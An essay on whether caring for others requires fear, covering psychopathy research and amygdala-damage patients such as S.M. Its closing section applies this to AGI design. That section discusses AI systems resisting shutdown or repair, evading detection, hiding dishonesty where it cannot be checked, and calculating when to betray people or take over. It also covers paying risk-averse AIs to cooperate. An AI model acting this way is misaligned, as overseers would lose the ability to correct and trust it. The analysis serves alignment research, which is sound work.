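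Some of the measures also overlap with what they are meant to predict. *Hearing a Feeling*, a study of how young children recognise emotion in music, used a parents' questionnaire designed for the STAR model. One of its thirteen items on sensitivity to threat is whether the child "knows I am upset by the tone of my voice". A child might know this because he fears his mother's anger, or because he pays attention to how she feels. If low scores on such items predict callousness, that may be partly because the items already measure it.

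Research on conscience has a similar problem. *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* examines whether fearlessness and a lack of parental warmth lead to psychopathic traits by weakening conscience. It notes that researchers have often defined conscience as guilt and empathy. But they also define callous-unemotional traits as a lack of guilt and empathy, so a weak conscience is bound to predict them. Kochanska's test of whether a child leaves the toys alone is better in this respect because it measures behaviour, but it doesn't show why the child obeys. A boy may leave the toys alone to please his mother and have no interest in how other children feel.

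### Recognising fear in other people

Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, argues for a more direct link between fear and concern. She thinks people who feel little fear struggle to recognise it in others and so fail to respond to it. If the girl doesn't see that her brother is frightened, she has no reason to climb up and help him. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems*, a Spanish study of children, includes a similar idea in its account of how a fearless temperament hinders empathy and guilt.

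In *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, Marsh cites evidence that psychopathic people have trouble recognising fear in faces, voices and bodies. She adds that people with amygdala damage also have this difficulty, along with weak conditioning and weak startle potentiation. In a 2012 experiment with Elise Cardinale, she asked people what emotion various statements would cause. Those with more psychopathic traits were worse at identifying the statements that would frighten someone, such as "I could easily hurt you", and thought it more acceptable to say them.

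Marsh's argument was strongest when psychopathic people's trouble recognizing emotions seemed to be specific to fear. In 2008 she and James Blair pooled twenty studies and, according to *Callous-Unemotional Traits in Adolescents' Daily Life*, found a difference for fear but none for anger, disgust or happiness. Later work has made the problem look more general. In 2012 Amy Dawel and colleagues pooled studies of faces and voices and found that psychopathic people also had trouble with other emotions, including pleasant ones. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of the brain research, describes psychopathic people's responses to all emotional expressions as muted. The study of 64 offenders that timed their responses to faces also found nothing specific to fear. People who misread every emotion may just pay little attention to faces, and a lack of fear wouldn't obviously explain why they misread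 happy ones.

Attention may even explain the difficulty in recognising fear. A frightened face is recognisable mostly by its wide eyes, and *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that people with amygdala damage fail to use information from the eyes about a threat. One of them is an American woman known as S.M., whose amygdala was destroyed on both sides of the brain by Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition. She hardly ever feels fear and is bad at recognising it in photographs. Yet in 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she recognised frightened faces about as well as other people when told to look at the eyes. Mark Dadds and colleagues then found that the same instruction helped boys with callous-unemotional traits.

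Telling S.M. where to look helped her recognise fear in others, which suggests that people don't need to feel fear themselves to understand it. She also understands the concept of fear. After watching frightening films that left her calm, she said that most people would probably find them scary. But recognising fear when told where to look is much less useful than noticing it unprompted. A child with S.M.'s difficulty might know that heights scare people but not notice that her brother is too scared to move.

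### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Marsh reasoned that if callous people respond weakly to other people's fear, unusually kind people should respond strongly. In 2014 her team published brain scans of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 20 who had not. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that the donors had a larger right amygdala, even after adjusting for their larger brains. They also responded more strongly to frightened faces and less strongly to angry ones.

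A later study, *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly altruism*, tested whether donors share other people's fear. While in a scanner, donors and other adults waited for pain, then watched a stranger wait for it. Activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in sensing the body's state, was more similar across the two situations in donors than in the other adults.

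Responsiveness to others' fear may start by seven months, when babies have had little time to learn that helping earns praise. In *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy*, the way babies looked at frightened faces at seven months predicted how much they helped an adult at fourteen months.

None of this shows that kind people care because they feel more fear themselves. They may notice frightened faces because they care about people. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* studied 347 people who had made rare sacrifices for others, including 27 who had received a Carnegie Medal for risking their lives to save someone. These altruists differed from other people most clearly in how much they valued others' welfare. They were also less likely to become distressed when someone else was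 in trouble, which makes sense because a rescuer who panics is less able to help.

The moral views of kidney donors also suggest that concern for others is separate from a general respect for rules. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 kidney donors with 58 similar people. The donors were more concerned about harm but no more concerned about the other moral principles measured, which include loyalty and authority. A theory of how fear teaches children to obey might therefore explain very little about why someone donates a kidney.

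### A woman almost without fear

S.M. is the best-known case for testing whether someone can care about others' welfare without feeling fear. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her. They took her to a pet shop, where she held a snake for three minutes and asked fifteen times to touch the larger, more dangerous ones. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark and poked one of the monsters in the head. She rated her fear at no more than 2 out of 10 in the shop and 0 throughout the haunted house.

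She does feel other emotions. Over three months, an electronic diary prompted her three times a day to rate fifty emotions, and she reported happiness, anger, sadness and disgust. Like Lykken's boy at the purse, she also fails to learn from danger. National Geographic's *Meet the woman without fear* describes how a man in a park once put a knife to her throat. When he let her go, she walked away calmly, and she went back to the park the next day.

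However, S.M. has no criminal convictions, although she has been the victim of many crimes. *Potential effects of severe bilateral amygdala damage on psychopathic personality features* (Lilienfeld, Sauvigné and colleagues, 2018) reports her answers to questionnaires about psychopathic traits. Compared with the general population, she was low in fear and self-control, two of the things that make psychopaths reckless. But she did not score high on coldheartedness or meanness, the traits closest to a lack of concern for others, and she had performed more heroic acts than average.

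This is good evidence that a severe lack of fear doesn't always make an adult callous, but Lykken never held that fearlessness was enough by itself. As the researchers point out, fearlessness might still be necessary for psychopathy, and one patient cannot show whether it raises the risk.

S.M.'s concern for others is less well documented than her lack of fear. Questionnaires show what she believes about herself, and a person can do something heroic because danger doesn't deter her. Her son told Feinstein's team that she once picked up a large snake from a road and put it in the grass. She may have wanted to save it, but she also finds snakes fascinating.

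S.M.'s diary raises another doubt. Only six of the fifty emotions got her lowest possible rating every time, and they were four words for fear or nervousness, "guilty" and "ashamed". Perhaps she had done nothing wrong in those three months, and Feinstein's team had no diaries from healthy people for comparison. But guilt may depend partly on a dread of having done harm or of being found out, so losing fear may weaken it too. *The Role of Amygdala in Self-Conscious Emotions in a Patient With Acquired Bilateral Damage* describes another patient who felt less shame, and attributes this to missing social cues. If S.M. does feel little guilt, her low meanness suggests that people can mind harming others without feeling guilty about it afterwards.

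### Panic from carbon dioxide

S.M. can still feel fear in some situations. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues had her and two other women with amygdala damage take one deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that all three panicked. They gasped, tried to tear off their masks, and later said the feeling was completely new to them. Only three of twelve healthy people panicked. If the damage made no difference, there was about a 4 per cent chance that all three patients would be among the six people who panicked.

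The team concluded that the amygdala triggers fear in response to external threats, while other regions can trigger it when the threat comes from inside the body. S.M. isn't frightened by snakes, but she can still feel terror, so her case can't show how a complete inability to feel fear would affect concern for others.

The women lacked apprehension beforehand. Many of the healthy people began to sweat just before they inhaled the gas, and their hearts sped up, but the women stayed calm until they breathed it in. Lykken thought that primary psychopaths lack this anticipatory anxiety, so S.M. is a better test of his hypothesis than her panic might suggest. She lacks the fear that he thought makes people hold back, yet she is not callous.

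Some psychologists doubt that amygdala damage alone explains S.M.'s fearlessness. Elizabeth Phelps, who studies emotion, told National Geographic that her own patients with severe amygdala damage felt fear in daily life, and that S.M. might be overplaying her calm because she knew something about her condition. Feinstein replied that his team had never told S.M. it was interested in fear, but he accepted that damage elsewhere in her brain might contribute. *Patient SM*, a page of notes for the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, lists abnormalities in two other regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

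*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* found that people with damage to that second region were less willing to work for rewards for somebody else, but as willing as anyone to work for their own. If S.M.'s abnormality there is serious, it should make her more selfish, which makes her low scores for meanness more surprising. The study also suggests that brain damage can reduce a person's concern for others in a way that has little to do with fear.

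Findings from other patients are consistent with S.M.'s case but add little to it. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* studied 40-year-old identical twin sisters with amygdala damage from Urbach-Wiethe disease. They behaved less anxiously than other women in a game where collecting rewards carried a risk. Neither met the criteria for any psychiatric disorder, which rules out antisocial personality disorder but not callousness.

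### Generosity after amygdala damage

Jack van Honk and his colleagues have tested how a group of people in South Africa with Urbach-Wiethe disease treat others. Their brain damage is mostly limited to the basolateral amygdala, the part of the amygdala that receives most of the information from the senses.

In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues, 2013), the patients played a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. The patients sent more than healthy people did. In a later version with repeated rounds, they kept investing as much with a partner who cheated them as with one who repaid them. In a game with no partner, they learned from gains but not from losses. Their generosity may therefore have come partly from an inability to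 learn that it was costing them money.

In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. Five patients with this damage and sixteen healthy people each named eight people from their lives and placed them on a scale of social distance from 1 (the person they felt closest to) to 100 (a stranger). They decided how much of a sum of money to share with each. Everyone tended to give less as the distance grew, but the patients gave less overall and their giving fell faster. Empathy, personality and the size of their social networks did not explain the difference.

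Researchers often describe this decline, which they call social discounting, with a simple formula:

amount given = A / (1 + kN)

A is the amount someone would give to a person at zero social distance, N is the social distance, and k is how quickly generosity falls as N increases. The table uses invented values of k to show how two people could treat their closest friends almost equally well but treat strangers very differently.

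| Share of A given at distance | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline (k = 0.02) | 98% | 83% | 50% | 33% |
| Fast decline (k = 0.1) | 91% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

The second person still cares about others. If the damage changed only k, a patient's concern would benefit fewer people. One of the five patients doesn't fit this description, because she gave little even to her closest friend. In so small a group, she could noticeably lower the average. But her results can't easily explain why the group's giving fell faster with distance, since her giving was low from the start.

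In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Tobias Kalenscher tries to reconcile the two results. He thinks the basolateral amygdala helps people adjust their behaviour to the situation, and that without it they fall back on simple rules. In the trust game the rule might be to trust people, and when sharing money it might be to keep the money unless the other person is very close. This would also fit *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022), in which patients given moral dilemmas refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands, whereas healthy people often agreed to sacrifice one for many.

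The explanation is plausible, but Kalenscher chose the rules after seeing the results, and with a different rule for each task, the theory could fit almost any behaviour. In a better test, researchers would predict which rule patients will follow in a new task before anyone tries it. The tasks may also differ in a simpler way, since someone who sends money in the trust game can hope to get more back, while someone who gives it away in the sharing task cannot.

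These patients are a poor test of whether concern for others depends on fear, because they don't seem to be fearless. In 2012 David Terburg and colleagues found that people with this damage were unusually alert to frightened faces. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* reports brain scans of five such people looking at threatening faces and bodies, which showed less activity than normal in one part of the brain and more in several others. If these patients share less with strangers, a lack of fear is probably not the reason. Phelps, in Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters*, describes the amygdala as a network that helps detect what people care about. Damage to it could therefore change how people treat strangers without changing how afraid they are.

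### When the damage happened

S.M.'s concern for others might have developed while she could still feel fear. If so, her case would not show that concern can develop without fear, just as the speech of someone who went deaf at thirty does not show that children can learn to speak as easily without hearing.

Accounts of S.M.'s childhood differ. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* places the damage very early in her life, while the University of Iowa writes that she had not felt terror since getting the disease in adolescence. S.M. herself remembers being afraid of the dark and screaming when her brother jumped out from behind a tree. A large Doberman once trapped her in a corner, which she describes as the only time she felt "gut-wrenching" fear. If these memories are accurate, she had several years in which a scolding could have frightened her and another child's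 fear could have felt familiar. Her case would then show that an adult can keep caring about others without much fear, but it would leave open whether a child can start to care without it.

S.M. lost nearly all of her fear, but perhaps too late to affect how her concern for others developed. Kochanska's relatively fearless children are better evidence on that point, because they had been that way since they were toddlers. But they still had more fear than S.M. has now, and Kochanska measured conscience more directly than concern.

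The small number of patients also limits what can be concluded. If researchers found five people who had felt no fear since birth, and none was callous, that would prove that concern can develop without fear. But the true rate of callousness among such people could still be as high as 45 per cent, because at that rate a sample of five would include no callous people about one time in twenty. A few patients can therefore refute the claim that concern always needs fear, but they cannot show whether fear usually helps concern to develop.

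Studying children with Urbach-Wiethe disease would provide a better test. Researchers could scan them repeatedly as the damage to the amygdala spread, measure their reactions to threats, and observe how they treated siblings and strangers. If those who lost their fear earliest became as kind as those who lost it late, fear would probably not be necessary for concern to develop. The disease is so rare that the study would need families from several countries, and it would still have to separate the effects of losing fear from the other effects of amygdala damage.

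## Whether an AGI built without fear could care

The same question arises for machines. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI that could learn almost any task a person can. A brain-like AGI would learn and develop motives through algorithms like those of the human brain. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, which scores what happens as good or bad and so shapes the AGI's motives. The human brain has an inborn equivalent, which scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Programmers could leave fear out of the AGI's reward function, but whether the machine could then care about anybody would depend on exactly what they had left out.

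### What "without fear" could mean

The designers of an AGI might leave out any penalty for expected harm to the machine itself. Such a machine would probably still try to avoid being shut down, because it could not achieve its goals once it was off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to protect itself and gather resources. So a machine could act cautiously without feeling anything like dread.

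Programmers might instead keep the penalty but leave out anxious attention. The machine would allow for danger when planning, but a new sign of danger would not interrupt what it was doing. It would resemble Newman's psychopathic prisoners, who reacted weakly to a threat when they had already settled on another goal.

The most drastic choice would be to leave out arousal altogether. Even without a body, a machine could have an equivalent of arousal, a signal that marks some moments as more important than others. In people, arousal accompanies joy, anger and interest as well as fear, so a machine without it would lack much more than fear.

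A penalty is not fear just because it is a negative number. Suppose a machine plays games of exactly 100 moves and scores 1 for each good move and 0 for each bad one. If a programmer subtracts 1 from every score, good moves earn 0 and bad ones earn -1. The machine now receives nothing but penalties, yet the total for every strategy has fallen by the same 100 points, so the best strategy is the same and the machine should learn to play the same way. (This would not hold if the machine could end the game early, since it would then have a reason to quit.)

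A closer counterpart of fear would be a state that arises before the harm, interrupts other activity and prepares the machine to escape. That might be enough to count as fear under Marsh's definition, but under LeDoux's the machine would also have to feel afraid, and nobody knows how to test a machine for that.

### Byrnes's compassion circuit

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, taught himself neuroscience largely to find out how the brain makes people care about each other. He set out a hypothesis about the mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and developed it in 2025, hoping that programmers could adapt the mechanism for a brain-like AGI.

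He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part issues the rewards. It can detect simple things such as a face or a spider's movement, but it has no direct access to the meaning of what a person has learned. When the six-year-old girl sees her brother stuck on the climbing frame, her knowledge that he is frightened exists only as unlabelled patterns in her cortex. Byrnes wanted to explain how those patterns could make her feel bad. His answer has four steps:

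1. Inborn detectors respond to her brother's face, voice and movements, and switch on a signal that she is thinking of a person. After some learning, the mere thought of him can switch it on too.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws her attention away from her own body. Any feeling that her thoughts represent at that moment is therefore probably his. Her brain has already learned, from her own experience, which patterns go with displeasure, so it can now detect his.
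3. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether his displeasure feels bad or good to her. If he is a friend, it feels bad, which is the basis of compassion. If he is an enemy, it feels good, which is the basis of spite.
4. Her arousal jumps for a moment when she notices and recognises him, and this scales the reaction up or down. The jump depends on how much seems to be at stake for her in dealing with him.

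Byrnes added arousal because someone can like two people equally and still react to them differently. He feels friendly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but his boss's feelings affect him more.

The brief reading in the second step is much less than empathy in the usual sense. The girl doesn't have to imagine being on the climbing frame, because a learned association between the sight of him and the idea of distress is enough.

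In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divided the circuit's effects on friendly relations into two kinds. Sympathy reward makes a person want their friends to be happy. Approval reward, which arises when a friend is thinking about the person, makes the person want that friend to think well of them. Byrnes thinks that much of people's pride, status-seeking and respect for rules comes from approval reward.

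All of this is speculative. Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors, but he calls his account of particular social instincts "oversimplified at best" and does not know which neurons hold the friend-or-enemy setting. The animal evidence is suggestive at most. Rats free only those trapped rats they are friendly with, but Byrnes admits that a simpler mechanism, such as a rewarding response to another rat's happy squeak, could explain why rats help each other.

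The hypothesis also isn't a finding about today's language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn largely by predicting text. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), Cameron Berg and Roshni Lulla made one of these models callous by strengthening internal features linked to psychopathy, narcissism and manipulativeness. Its answers to new scenarios became far more exploitative and aggressive, but its ability to work out what people feel remained intact. The experiment shows that a machine can understand feelings without giving them any weight, but not whether arousal would lead a different kind of machine to give them weight.

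### A friend in distress

Byrnes gives no numbers, but a simple equation shows how his circuit could work:

value of relieving distress = arousal × sign × distress

The sign is 1 for a friend and -1 for an enemy. Suppose a friend's distress scores 10 and the agent would lose 4 by helping. The agent helps if relieving the distress is worth more than what the agent would lose.

| Agent | Arousal towards the friend | Value of relief | Cost of helping | Does it help? |
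|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Low arousal | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | No |
| No fear, but ordinary arousal towards people | 1 | 10 | 4 | Yes |

The fearless agent helps because the equation does not include fear for itself. The equation does include arousal, and the agent stops helping when arousal falls below 0.4. A machine with no arousal at all would place no value on relief or on an enemy's suffering, so it would be indifferent to people but not spiteful.

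Fear and arousal are harder to separate in practice. Byrnes suggests that tall people raise our arousal because they could beat us up, and that a boss does so because he can affect our lives. Removing fear from a machine might therefore also reduce its response to people who mattered to it mainly as threats. A friend's feelings would still matter to it if something else, such as affection, kept its arousal towards the friend high.

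A very powerful AGI could have this problem with everybody. *Social drives 1* lists seeing someone as unimportant among the things that weaken sympathy. If arousal depends on how much another person can affect the agent, and no single human can affect the AGI much, its arousal towards humans may be low even if its programmers copied the human circuit exactly. The programmers would have to make its arousal depend on something else, such as how much is at stake for the other person, and nobody has tested whether that would work.

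### Looking away from suffering

The table leaves out an easier way for the agent to end its discomfort, which is to stop thinking about the friend. Byrnes points out that sympathy reward gives people a motive to do this, since another person's suffering is unpleasant to them only while they think about it. They can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, hardly a person, or doing fine.

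He finds it more puzzling that anyone ever keeps paying attention. Part of his answer is that anxiety involuntarily pulls people's attention back to what is upsetting. This gives fear a second possible role in concern for others, separate from arousal.

Suppose looking away takes an effort of 1, and a share r of the friend's distress keeps coming back to mind. With arousal at 1, the total burden of looking away is 1 + 10r, while the burden of helping is still 4. The agent does better to help only if r is above 0.3. If anxiety brings back half the distress, the burden of looking away is 6 and the agent helps. If only a tenth comes back, the burden is 2 and the agent leaves its friend to suffer. So an agent could have ordinary arousal towards people and still neglect them because nothing made it keep thinking about them.

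Motives other than anxiety could also hold an AGI's attention. Byrnes mentions love, a general drive to think about other people, and the pleasure of imagining that others admire one's compassion. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he suggests making it rewarding for an AGI to pay attention to people. If that worked, an AGI without anxiety would have little reason to stop paying attention to them.

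More distress would not necessarily help. Byrnes compares sympathy to picking up litter in a park. Someone who sees one piece may pick it up, but someone who finds a dumpster's worth goes to another part of the park. An AGI that found human suffering overwhelming might likewise become very good at not noticing it. Marsh's altruists, who cared more about others but were less easily distressed, suggest a better model.

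### Low arousal in people

If the hypothesis is right, Byrnes predicts that thrill-seekers and other people with low arousal will seek status more than they feel compassion. He reasons that they hardly react to a glimpse of someone across the street but do react to eye contact, a stronger stimulus. A person who makes eye contact with them is usually thinking about them, so they mostly learn to care about how others feel towards them.

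Suppose two women each notice other people 100 times a day, and on 40 of those occasions the other person is looking at them. The ordinary woman reacts every time, so 40 per cent of her reactions concern someone who is thinking about her. The low-arousal woman reacts on 35 of those 40 occasions but on only 10 of the other 60, so about 78 per cent of her reactions concern someone who is thinking about her.

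Byrnes has not checked this prediction and does not consider it strong. Existing research on boldness tests it poorly, because boldness questionnaires correlate only weakly with bodily reactions. A better study would measure people's arousal when they see someone who is not looking at them, then observe whether they help strangers and how hard they work for praise.

He has also guessed, with low confidence, that some form of general under-arousal underlies the central cases of antisocial personality disorder, and that other people get the diagnosis because of a problem with anger. In support he cites Adrian Raine's view that a low resting heart rate is the best bodily predictor of which young people will become violent criminals, but violent crime is a poor measure of callousness. He also mentions that very callous children behaved better when the psychologist Daniel Waschbusch gave them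 a stimulant. Stimulants also improve attention and self-control, so this result fits Newman's theory just as well.

The laboratory evidence on general under-arousal is mixed. Psychopathic prisoners sweated weakly at pleasant sounds, which fits Byrnes's guess, but the normal pupil responses to pleasant pictures and the faster heartbeats of Hare's prisoners do not fit it.

Byrnes thinks arousal may make all good things seem better and all bad things seem worse. If so, general under-arousal would also make helping seem less of a burden. At an arousal of 0.2, relief would be worth 2 and the burden of helping would be only 0.8, so the agent would still help. Low arousal makes an agent callous only if it weakens the response to other people more than the response to the agent's own interests.

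Low arousal alone would not make anyone cruel, since it weakens spite as much as compassion. Byrnes suggests that under-aroused people are often bored, and that some hurt others for the excitement. That would explain some cruelty, but it is an extra assumption, and most bored people don't hurt others.

### Learning from punishment

Blair's team found that psychopathic offenders learned poorly from losses. Other writers on AI safety take this as a warning and propose that programmers make sure an AI learns as well from punishment as from reward. They worry that this may not happen by default, partly because programmers find it easier to specify what a machine should do than what it should not. People may also be reluctant to punish machines that might be able to suffer.

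The comparison with psychopaths is weaker than it looks, because a typical reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error from scores, combines gains and losses into one number. It has no separate punishment system that could be weak, as Gray's behavioural inhibition system might be in a psychopath. The proposal's supporters accept that the lesson is hard to apply to current methods, but expect it to matter more for machines that keep learning while in use and pursue many goals at once.

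Byrnes suspects that the offenders in Blair's study were able to learn, but found the losses less unpleasant or enjoyed pressing the button. He also doubts that concern comes from punishment. He does not think that being scolded for breaking society's rules made him want his children to be free of suffering, and he predicts that a psychopath raised entirely on rewards would still be a psychopath. In support, he cites twin and adoption studies in which growing up in the same home had little effect on adult behaviour.

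That evidence would also trouble Lykken, since he put so much weight on parental skill. But these studies mostly describe ordinary children in ordinary homes, and could easily miss a large effect on the few very fearless ones. Kochanska's studies suggest that the right kind of parenting does matter for fearless toddlers, at least while they are young.

To prevent harm by punishment alone, programmers would have to penalise every harmful act, including ones nobody had thought of. If they penalised an AGI for lying to its users, it might learn to avoid lying only where they could check. An AGI that cared whether people were harmed would also have a reason to avoid harmful acts that its programmers had not foreseen.

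The same proposal recommends that an AI should automatically consider how its actions would affect others. It draws on a 2018 experiment in which Drayton and colleagues tested 106 male offenders. Each man saw a figure in a room with dots on the walls and had to report how many dots he himself could see. Most people answer more slowly when the figure can see a different number, because they can't help registering its point of view. Men with higher psychopathy scores slowed down less, although they had no unusual difficulty reporting what the figure saw when asked. They seemed able to take another's perspective but less likely to do so unprompted.

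Byrnes tentatively suggests that psychopathic people find it unrewarding to think about others' minds and so never form the habit. If he is right, programmers who forced an AGI to model people's feelings before every action would still have to give it a reason to care about the result, since fraudsters often know very well what their victims feel and defraud them anyway.

### Whether caring requires vulnerability

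The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that a machine needs to be vulnerable to care about others. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a report from the University of Southern California, explains his reasoning. Developers have mostly taught AI to predict emotions and produce sympathetic replies. Human sociopaths learn to do this too, and it does not stop them from hurting people. Damasio thinks an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

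In a 2019 paper, he and a colleague outlined how to give a machine something to protect. The machine would have internal variables that represent its health, and it would try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance, and good ones would restore it.

The argument combines two requirements, that the machine can be harmed and that harm to others affects it in a similar way. Vulnerability alone does not make anyone kind, since psychopathic people also feel hunger and pain. Crable writes that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, which is nearly the opposite of what Lykken believed about primary psychopaths. If an AGI's health depended only on its own battery and memory, it would have a reason to look after those but not people.

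The link to other people's welfare, which is close to Byrnes's sympathy reward, would make the machine care. Programmers could try to build this link without making the machine afraid for itself. If human distress directly lowered the machine's reward, the machine would have a reason to relieve that distress even if nothing could damage the machine.

A weaker version of Damasio's claim is harder to dismiss, because in Byrnes's circuit the brain recognises another person's displeasure using what it learned from its own. A machine that had never experienced anything like displeasure would have nothing to learn from. But a machine that experienced frustration or disappointment might learn enough without ever being afraid, because the compassion circuit responds to displeasure in general. Byrnes also considers letting an AGI watch many videos of people, then searching inside it for the concepts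 it has formed of their emotions and connecting those to its rewards. If that is possible, the machine may not need human-like feelings of its own. He has not worked out how to keep the connection accurate as the machine keeps learning.

Giving a machine something to lose is also risky. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown for immoral behaviour could teach it to evade detection. A machine that protects its own health might resist repairs. Damasio's machine would be safer if harming people upset its balance but being caught did not.

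### Approval and the fear of getting caught

Even an AGI with strong sympathy could do terrible things. Byrnes thinks sympathy reward alone would lead it to maximise people's pleasure regardless of what they wanted, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin.

He thinks approval reward restrains this tendency in humans. People take pride in being the sort of person their friends admire, and friends usually admire honesty and respect for others' wishes. He would therefore like to give an AGI both rewards but leave out the hostile impulses that the circuit produces towards enemies.

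However, approval might restrain people only because others could find them out. Byrnes considers this objection in an imagined argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AGI powerful enough to be sure of never getting caught would not be deterred this way. The optimist replies that Byrnes dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them openly. In the optimist's view, he fears failing to be honest, and honesty is part of how he sees himself. Byrnes concludes that such motives could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if programmers set them up correctly.

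He then distinguishes this pride from caution. "Risk-aversion is a very different thing from niceness", he writes, because a callous AGI that was afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

Suppose a callous machine would gain G by betraying people successfully and lose L if it failed. It does better to betray them when its chance of success is above:

L / (G + L)

If G and L are both 100, the machine acts once its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Raising L to 1,000 lifts that threshold to 91 per cent, and raising it to 10,000 lifts it to 99 per cent. A more fearful machine waits for better odds, but it will still act if a plan is safe enough. If the machine also cares about people and counts the harm to them as a loss of 150, success is worth 100 - 150 = -50, so it has no reason to betray them even when it is certain to get away with it.

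Similarly, fear of a slap gives the boy no reason to leave the coins in the purse once he is sure his mother won't notice.

### Making AI cautious on purpose

Waiting can still be valuable if people use the time well. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies train AI systems to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the one before. Such an AI would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to have bad goals, people could pay it to cooperate.

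Forethought suggests this formula for how much an AI should value its wealth:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. u never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. With α at 0.01, an even chance of taking over the universe is worth about 0.5 to the AI. If it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $394, the offer is worth slightly more than 0.5, so it cooperates. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand about 98 per cent of the universe under the same conditions. Paid over time, $394 comes to roughly 10 cents a day, though Forethought recommends paying much more to allow for mistakes.

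A machine could be cautious in this way without being afraid in any of the senses above. The formula contains only a rule about how much additional wealth is worth, with no anticipatory state that interrupts the machine or prepares it to escape. Too much caution could also backfire. Forethought warns that if α were too high, the AI might steal $10 when it was almost certain to succeed, rather than cooperate for a larger but less certain payment.

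Forethought suggests that risk aversion is a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. It treats risk aversion as an extra safeguard alongside attempts to give AI good goals. It accepts the limitation Byrnes describes. Since u can't exceed 1, an AI that is 99 per cent sure of a successful takeover and 95 per cent sure of getting paid will rebel however much it is offered. Forethought proposes making deals earlier, with weaker systems that could reveal their bad goals or help make their successors safe.

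Byrnes doubts that this would produce good safety research. If a company paid a risk-averse AI only when people accepted its advice, the AI might tell them what they wanted to hear. Supporters of the proposal would pay it for doing the work whether or not people took its advice, and add a bonus years later if people had survived and judged the advice good. The bonus would work only if someone could eventually tell good advice from bad and the AI trusted people to pay. An AGI that cared about people would have a reason to give them good advice without the bonus.
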